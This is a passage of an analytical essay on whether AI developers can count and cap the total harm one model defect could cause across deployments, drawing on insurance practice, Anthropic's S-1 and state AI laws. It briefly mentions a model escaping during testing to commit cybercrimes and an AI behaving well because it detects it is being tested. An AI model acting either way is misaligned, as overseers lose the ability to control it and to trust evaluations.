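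The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It sells AI liability policies with limits of up to $50 million and links them to audits against its own safety standard. Three of the paper's authors, including Trout, work there, which the paper discloses when it compares that standard with others. The paper forecasts that AI cover could reach billions of dollars per business by 2030, which would be very good for the company. Other authors work for insurers. Kalinich is also an author, so the paper is not independent support for his distinction. The risks it describes may still be real, but buyers should be more sceptical of its claim that insurance can manage them.

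### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic filed an S-1 with the American securities regulator in October 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public. An S-1 must describe the main risks to the business. One risk in Anthropic's filing is that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

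Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is. As EconoTimes summarises it, the warning also doesn't distinguish between one enormous accident and a defect that does a little harm to each of thousands of customers. Some of the dangers in the filing can't be insured at all. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and insurance can't compensate for extinction because no one would survive to receive the payment.

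In *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports that insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That claim did not come from the company's deployments, but it shows that even without a catastrophe, a developer can owe more than its insurers will pay. Insurance for Anthropic's directors and officers is also becoming more expensive.

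The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no maximum. Leung and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all offer customers indemnities, mainly for claims over intellectual property or a model's output. They consider these promises narrow because no provider will accept open-ended liability for every deployment. But an indemnity that covers a narrow set of claims can still have no limit on the amount. If a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, thousands of customers might ask the developer to pay at the same time. CrowdStrike capped what it owed its customers, and insurers cap nearly every policy they sell. A developer that gives its customers uncapped indemnities takes on some of their accumulated exposure.

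A developer can also insure itself by keeping enough money to pay claims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A $50 million policy would add less than 0.04 percent to that. EconoTimes reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so the company takes in $50 million about every 13 hours. A company this size has little use for the policies now on sale. It would need cover for losses of many billions, which insurers do not offer.

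However, much of the $131 billion may be spent before a disaster happens. It is not reserved for claims, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A developer could protect part of the money by putting it in a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that insures only the developer, where the money would be harder to spend on chips. But the developer would still bear the whole loss, and no developer has enough money to cover the most extreme harm.

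### A mutual, a bond or a government guarantee

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They suggest several other ways to pay for such disasters, all with precedents in other industries.

One option is a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American plant operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, with the backing of a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. AI developers could do something similar, but they would have to pay in a large sum beforehand and let inspectors who also work for their competitors see how their models fail.

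Suppose five developers each put $4 billion into a mutual. If one of them causes a loss of $15 billion, the mutual can pay all of it, using $11 billion of the other members' money. But if attackers exploit a weakness that all five share and each developer owes $10 billion, the mutual has only $20 billion to pay $50 billion of claims. Each developer would get back just the $4 billion it put in. A mutual would protect a developer much better against a defect unique to its own model than against one its competitors share. The research on errors shared by models from different companies suggests that shared defects are a real concern.

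Leung and colleagues think mutuals are plausible among AI users in the same industry, such as hospitals. These might work well for ordinary mistakes, but they could be worse than a mutual of developers for a shared failure mode, since most of the hospitals might use the same model and would all claim at the same time.

Developers or their insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the whole amount in advance, so the money is certain to be there. A bond needs a trigger that everybody can measure, such as the wind speed of a hurricane. Leung and colleagues list some candidates for AI, including an outage, the rollback of a model, or total claims above a threshold, but the market has not accepted any of them.

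A bond with a badly chosen trigger can miss large losses or pay out for small ones. The model in the earlier $60 million example kept running normally while it paid forged invoices, so a bond that paid only after an outage would have paid nothing. A long outage could trigger the same bond even if customers had switched to another provider and lost very little. Investors would also charge more because they would know much less than the developer about how likely a failure was. They have similar worries about cyber risk, and catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance.

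Trout and colleagues look to governments to cover the largest disasters. Their main model is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, which they describe as having three layers. Ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In a $20 billion accident, the government would pay $6.5 billion. An AI version would need a law that set the size of each layer and specified which companies had to contribute. In return for its guarantee, the government could demand safety measures or charge a premium.

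Terrorism insurance is the other precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, so flights and large construction projects stopped. Insurers began to offer cover again after the US government agreed to share the cost of future attacks. Such a guarantee pays only after the government has certified an event and insured losses have passed a threshold. These conditions are easier to establish for an attack that everybody has seen than for a defect that produces seemingly unrelated claims over two years. The guarantee also reimburses insurers only for claims they have accepted, so it would do little for a developer whose insurers had excluded the event.

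Leung and colleagues expect a government guarantee to come last, if at all, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to consider one. Congress created the terrorism insurance programme only after September 11, once the market for that insurance had collapsed.

### Would cover make a developer careless?

A company that does not have to pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main objection to letting developers pass on their exposure. The objection is strongest for government guarantees, which Leung and colleagues rate worst for moral hazard of the six arrangements they compare. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that the terrorism programme has made the problem worse. Insurance against crime may also encourage criminals to choose victims whose insurers will pay a ransom.

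Defenders of insurance reply that an insurer has its own money at stake, so it will inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear power, where safer plants have paid up to 40 percent less for insurance. Serious incidents have become much rarer since Three Mile Island, and nuclear insurers have become confident enough to keep more of the risk themselves. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent in the economy as a whole.

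Neither example proves that insurers make their customers safer. Insurers prefer customers with good security, so the insured German companies might have done better even without insurance. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators faced stricter regulation as well as their mutual's inspections. They also set up the mutual because an accident could destroy their own plants, and that risk gave every member a strong reason to be careful. A developer loses nothing comparable when its model sends a customer's money to the wrong account.

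Discounts would also have little effect on a large developer now. If a $50 million policy cost $5 million a year, a 40 percent discount would save $2 million, or about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. An insurer would have more influence if customers or the law required the developer to be insured, because the insurer could then threaten to withdraw cover.

The objection that insurance makes a developer less careful assumes that an uninsured developer pays for the harm it causes. The objection is weaker where contracts or the law already leave most of that cost with deployers and the public. In those cases, insurance does little to reduce the developer's incentive to be careful, and the insurer may inspect the developer.

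A contract can also keep the developer careful by making it pay part of every loss, such as the first $10 million. But as with the thermostat maker, how much the developer pays depends on how the policy counts losses. If the policy treated the $60 million invoice fault as 1,200 separate losses, the developer would pay the full $60 million itself.

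## Which differences between insurers and AI developers matter?

A developer that counts its deployments and limits its losses would still differ from an insurer in what it owes, what it sells and who checks its figures. Some of these differences make exposure management less useful to a developer, while others only make the record of insurer failures a poor guide to developers.

### A developer can do great harm and stay solvent

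When a hurricane damages an insured house, the insurer owes the owner for the damage it promised to cover, so its solvency is a fair test of whether its customers will be paid. But much of the harm from an AI model falls on other people and never becomes the developer's debt.

Suppose a faulty model gives bad financial advice that costs two million people $5,000 each, or $10 billion in all. Most never connect their loss with the model. The developer pays $200 million, 2 percent of the harm, to the few who sue, and stays in business. A competitor whose model hurt nobody might go bankrupt the same year because its customers preferred a newer product. A study in which developers were judged by whether they went bankrupt would rank the harmful developer above the harmless one.

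Developers may well fail for reasons unrelated to harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that many AI startups probably see falling behind their competitors as a greater threat to their survival than a rare, enormous liability. If they stop growing, their investors may leave. Even a long list of failed developers would therefore be weak evidence of how well they had managed their exposure.

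Developers lose business over some of the harm their models cause. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders, and expects the market to discourage the first kind. But research Trout reviews finds that companies take less care when customers can't see how safe a product is, and a rare defect in thousands of deployments is hard for any one customer to see before it causes harm. Outsiders, such as a patient harmed by a hospital's model, have no contract with the developer to cancel.

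A developer can limit the harm to everyone instead of only its own losses. It would record in its register the harm each deployment could do to deployers, their customers and strangers, and add up those harms the same way it would add up its own losses. The register would still miss harm from models that nobody has deployed, such as Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. Insurers' track record would also be weak support for this practice, because an insurer that survives a storm has kept its own debts within its means rather than kept harm to other people within a limit.

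### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to compensate the people it might harm. Such a firm has too little reason to prevent extreme harm because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, and could halve that chance by spending $100 million a year. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by $250 million a year, so society would gain from it. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $25 million a year. If it considers only its own money, it will not take the precaution.

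Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from research on environmental damage, including Boomhower's (2019) study of oil and gas drilling companies. Compulsory insurance can help, because the insurer charges the company every year for the risk of a disaster the company could never pay for itself. A small opposing effect makes prevention slightly cheaper than it looks, because a company that loses everything in a disaster would have lost its prevention budget too. In the example, this reduces the effective cost of the $100 million precaution to $99.5 million. The discount is large only if disasters are likely.

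Insurers have the same weakness. If a hurricane struck, the owners of a Florida insurer with $120 of surplus for each house could lose their investment, but they would not have to pay the full cost of the damage. This is one reason regulators require insurers to hold capital.

Trout tested which developers might be judgment-proof in 2025 by asking whether each could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many startups plausibly could not. Trout was unsure about Anthropic, which might have been able to raise more money. Anthropic now has $131 billion, so it could pay $20 billion but not $200 billion.

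The example above may exaggerate the problem because it counts only the money a developer has today. Trout points out that a company also loses its future profits if it goes bankrupt. If the developer expected future profits worth $45 billion, it would have $50 billion to lose in all, and the precaution would be worth $250 million to it as well.

Trout concludes that competition distorts developers' decisions more than an inability to pay. Fixing frequent mistakes can win a developer customers, but working on rare disasters brings no reliable advantage. Trout supports this with press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers neglect safety but doesn't show by how much, and Trout's employer would gain from the compulsory insurance that the article proposes.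 Whether the main cause is competition or an inability to pay, a developer might know exactly how much harm a common failure mode could do and still have too little reason to reduce it.

### Does a developer have anything like capital?

An insurer compares its probable maximum loss with its capital. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why harm from AI agents has no equivalent buffer.

One difference is that the harms AI agents cause have no common unit. An insurer can add fire claims to storm claims in dollars, but a single session with an AI agent might leak a password, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between leaked customer records and dollars, and that setting one only hides a value judgement.

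A developer also can't substitute one safeguard for another as freely as an insurer can substitute one dollar for another. An insurer that needs $50 million of capital and raises $10 million needs $40 million more, whatever kind of claim it expects, but a developer can't exchange hours of human review for the ability to reverse a payment. The strength of a safeguard also changes with the circumstances. It can fall during an attack, just when the developer needs it most, whereas a million dollars of capital is worth the same during the attack as before it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the ability to repair harm multiplies the average harm by 1 − ψ, where ψ (psi) is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. If those chances are 80 and 50 percent, ψ is 0.4, and a $1 million mistake costs $600,000 on average. If an attacker tampers with the logs and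 cuts the chance of detection to 20 percent, ψ falls to 0.1 and the same mistake costs $900,000 on average.

The remaining reason is that some harm is irreversible. A reserve can cover a financial loss, but it can't make stolen medical records secret again. Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single capital figure with the set of all combinations of safeguards that would make a deployment acceptable. For example, one combination might cap payments at $1,000 without a reviewer and another might allow up to $10,000 with one, but every combination would forbid the agent from deleting backups.

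These reasons matter much less for financial losses. The forged invoices in the earlier example cost deployers $60 million, and a developer could set aside that amount to repay them. Liability insurers have also long managed their exposure to deaths and injuries in dollars, although payments can't undo those harms. Dollars are adequate for adding up what the insurers owe, but not for measuring everything the victims have lost.

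A developer can also set a limit without holding capital to back it, and can set a separate limit for each kind of harm. For example, it could cap the number of deployments that can make irreversible payments at 500, and the number of patient records that one model version can reach at ten million.

However, a limit chosen by a developer's board is easier to ignore than one set by capital. The board can raise its limit from 500 deployments to 700 at its next meeting, while the house insurer could not vote to have more than $50 million of capital. To prevent such changes, the developer could publish the limit or promise a regulator to keep it.

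### One family of models

An insurer with too many houses on one coast can sell its next policies inland, but an AI developer's next customer will probably use the same model as the last one, or a closely related one. A developer that sells to hospitals as well as airlines is less exposed to a court ruling about airlines, but any defect in the model could still affect both groups. Nagaraj and Lee list diversification among the banking practices that fail for agents that share a model.

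Offering unrelated models would help, but might not be enough if the agents depend on one another. Nagaraj and Lee also analyze agents that imitate each other more when conditions are bad. These agents can fail together even if no two use the same model.

A developer would lose more business from a limit than an insurer would, because it can't easily spread its risk. The house insurer could have kept 416 houses in the path of the storm and replaced the other 584 with houses elsewhere. If the developer in the invoice example let only 500 of its 1,200 riskiest deployers move money, the other 700 might go to a competitor.

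The developer could instead sell those 700 a safer version of the service, in which the model prepares payments and an employee approves them. The defect would remain, but the total at risk would fall if the employees caught some of the forged invoices. A developer can therefore vary what its deployments are allowed to do even if it can't vary the model much. It also needs an accurate count more than an insurer that can spread its risks, because it has fewer ways to make up for a bad one.

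### The power to stop the storm

A developer can patch, roll back or withdraw a faulty model, while an insurer can't stop a hurricane. A developer can also reduce its exposure much faster. If it controls the relevant software and knows which deployments a defect affects, it could switch off payments for all of them within hours of finding the defect. An insurer usually has to wait until a policy comes up for renewal, and after Hurricane Andrew, Florida limited how many policies an insurer could drop in a year.

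Once a disaster has begun, an insurer can use its list of houses to estimate claims and send out inspectors. A register of deployments is more useful to a developer, which can use it to stop the losses.

This power doesn't extend to harm that is complete as soon as it happens. If a developer's agents together have a one-in-10,000 chance each day of permanently destroying an important database, the chance that they destroy it within a year is about 3.6 percent. Nagaraj and Lee's proof about irreversible harm implies that monitoring won't change that chance if nothing can intercept the action, so the developer has to take away the agents' ability to destroy the database.

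A developer's control can also weaken as customers come to depend on its model. If a hospital has rebuilt its admissions process around a model, suddenly withdrawing it might do more harm than the defect. Like the Florida insurers, a developer that lets its exposure grow for years may be unable to reduce it quickly. And because a developer can change thousands of deployments at once, one faulty update can break them all, as CrowdStrike's did.

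A developer with this much control should spend its money on fixing the defects it knows about rather than on counting deployments. Exposure limits are for the defects it hasn't found, which every model so far has had.

### Six months of history

Records of Atlantic hurricanes go back to 1851, but a developer may replace a model within months, which leaves little time to observe rare events. If an event has not happened in n years and its chance stays the same from year to year, an analyst can be 95 percent confident that it happens fewer than about 3/n times a year. That upper limit is about once in 57 years after 170 years without the event, but about six times a year after only six months.

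The developer's 10,000 deployments provide plenty of evidence about independent failures, but a common failure mode would affect them together, so for estimating the risk of such a failure they amount to a single six-month record.

Experience with older models helps only if the new ones are similar. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in two years, so an insurer that based its prices on losses from two years ago would be using data from a very different product.

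Attackers make prediction even harder. Nagaraj and Lee contrast the recessions that cause bank losses with attackers who study a company's defences and look for ways around them. They also warn that an AI system may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, a problem that banks don't have with their loans.

As with cyber risk, a larger exposure can also attract attacks. Suppose an attack costs $2 million to develop and earns the attacker $500 per deployment. The attacker would lose $500,000 by attacking 3,000 deployments but make a profit of $3 million by attacking 10,000. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result for attacks whose cost doesn't depend on the number of targets.

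AI developers have an advantage in that they can test a model millions of times before releasing it, which nobody can do with the weather. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use the results of such tests in place of the claims history they would normally use.

Counts and caps also work without a forecast. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of an arms race between attackers and defenders, removing a dangerous ability works against attackers of any skill level, while detection has to keep improving to stay equally effective. But a more capable AI model may have new dangerous abilities, which the developer would also have to remove.

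### Who could demand a developer's figures?

Insurers improved their records partly because of outside pressure. Regulators set rules for their capital, rating agencies tested whether they could survive a catastrophe, and reinsurers wanted to know what they were covering. All of these groups, along with policyholders, cared whether the insurer could pay its debts.

Rating agencies and insurers would put less pressure on an AI developer to manage its accumulated exposure than similar organisations put on an insurer. An agency that rated a developer's bonds would be protecting lenders, who lose nothing from harm the developer never has to pay for. Insurers have little influence over a company that hardly needs their policies. The pressure would have to come mainly from governments and customers.

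The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish its intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. None of these documents has to include the number of deployments, their permissions or the total harm that one fault could do. Because the threshold is based on training, a model trained with less computing could fall outside the law even if it had far more deployments.

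Liability insurers write aggregation clauses to settle whether many losses with a common cause count as one incident, but the law's definitions leave this open. The definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". The model must also have helped somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If a defect led agents at 20,000 businesses to defraud customers of $60,000 at each business, the total loss would be $1.2 billion. That would pass the threshold if the fraud counted as one incident, but not if each business counted as a separate incident.

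New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires the same published reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers.

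Large developers must also file a statement with this office every two years. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the statement to include the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It also lets the office decide what other information the statement must contain, and consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office might therefore be able to ask for a breakdown of deployments by model version and permission without a new law, although a developer could challenge this in court. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would be small for a company with revenue in the billions. Other violations, such as failing to report an incident, carry larger penalties of up to $3 million.

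New York's attorney general announced a team to enforce the RAISE Act on November 17, and registration has opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers would probably object to publishing details of their customers, but they could give regulators exposure figures in confidence. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. That platform could presumably carry exposure figures too.

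Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws may not last, because in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a federal bill that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care might encourage developers to track their exposure, since a court could ask whether a careful company would have known how many customers a fault could affect.

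The European Union's AI Act regulates models partly according to how widely people use them. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm that can spread through the products built on a model. When the European Commission decides whether a model poses such a risk, it can consider the number of users, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, and the Commission can request further information to check compliance. This gives the Commission a reason to ask about deployments, but the Act does not require a register of them or limit the total harm that one fault could do across them.

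Customers could also ask developers for figures. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a senior New York regulator has told banks and insurers that powerful new AI models may justify updating their risk assessments. A bank might then ask a developer which faults could affect the bank's own deployment. It has much less reason to ask how the same faults would affect 10,000 other businesses, so a regulator would still need to collect the total across all customers.

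AI developers lack pressure to manage accumulated exposure today, but that could change. American regulators added a catastrophe charge to insurers' required capital only in 2017, 25 years after Hurricane Andrew.

### Which differences weaken the practice?

Some differences between insurers and AI developers would make exposure management less effective for a developer. Others would weaken only the inference from insolvency. In those cases, a developer could still use the method well, but insurers' survival would be no evidence that it had done so.

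| Difference | What it weakens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls mostly on others | Only the inference | A developer can count harm to others, but its solvency doesn't measure that harm |
| Developers fail for unrelated reasons | Only the inference | Bankruptcies reveal little about exposure |
| No capital to set the limit | Mostly the inference | A board can set limits in other units, though it can also raise them |
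| Irreversible harm | The practice | Money and rollbacks come too late, so only prevention helps |
| Too little reason to prevent extreme harm | The practice | A developer may know its exposure and not reduce it |
| One family of models | The practice | Limits cost more sales |
| Short history and attackers who adapt | The practice | Probable maximum loss becomes unreliable, though counts and caps still work |
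| Little outside pressure | The practice | Nobody else checks the figures or enforces the limit |

Some differences make accumulated exposure harder for AI developers to manage than for insurers, so insurers' record is weaker evidence that developers can do it. The most damaging are the lack of incentive and the lack of outside pressure, since they can leave a developer with an accurate register of its exposure and no reason to act on it. These are also the easiest differences for a government to change, because it could require developers to report their exposure and keep it within a limit, whereas it could not supply a century of records for a new model.

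The developer's control over its model makes exposure management more useful, so this difference belongs in neither group. It is still a reason not to rely on the insurers' record, because insurers could only prepare for a storm and pay for the damage.
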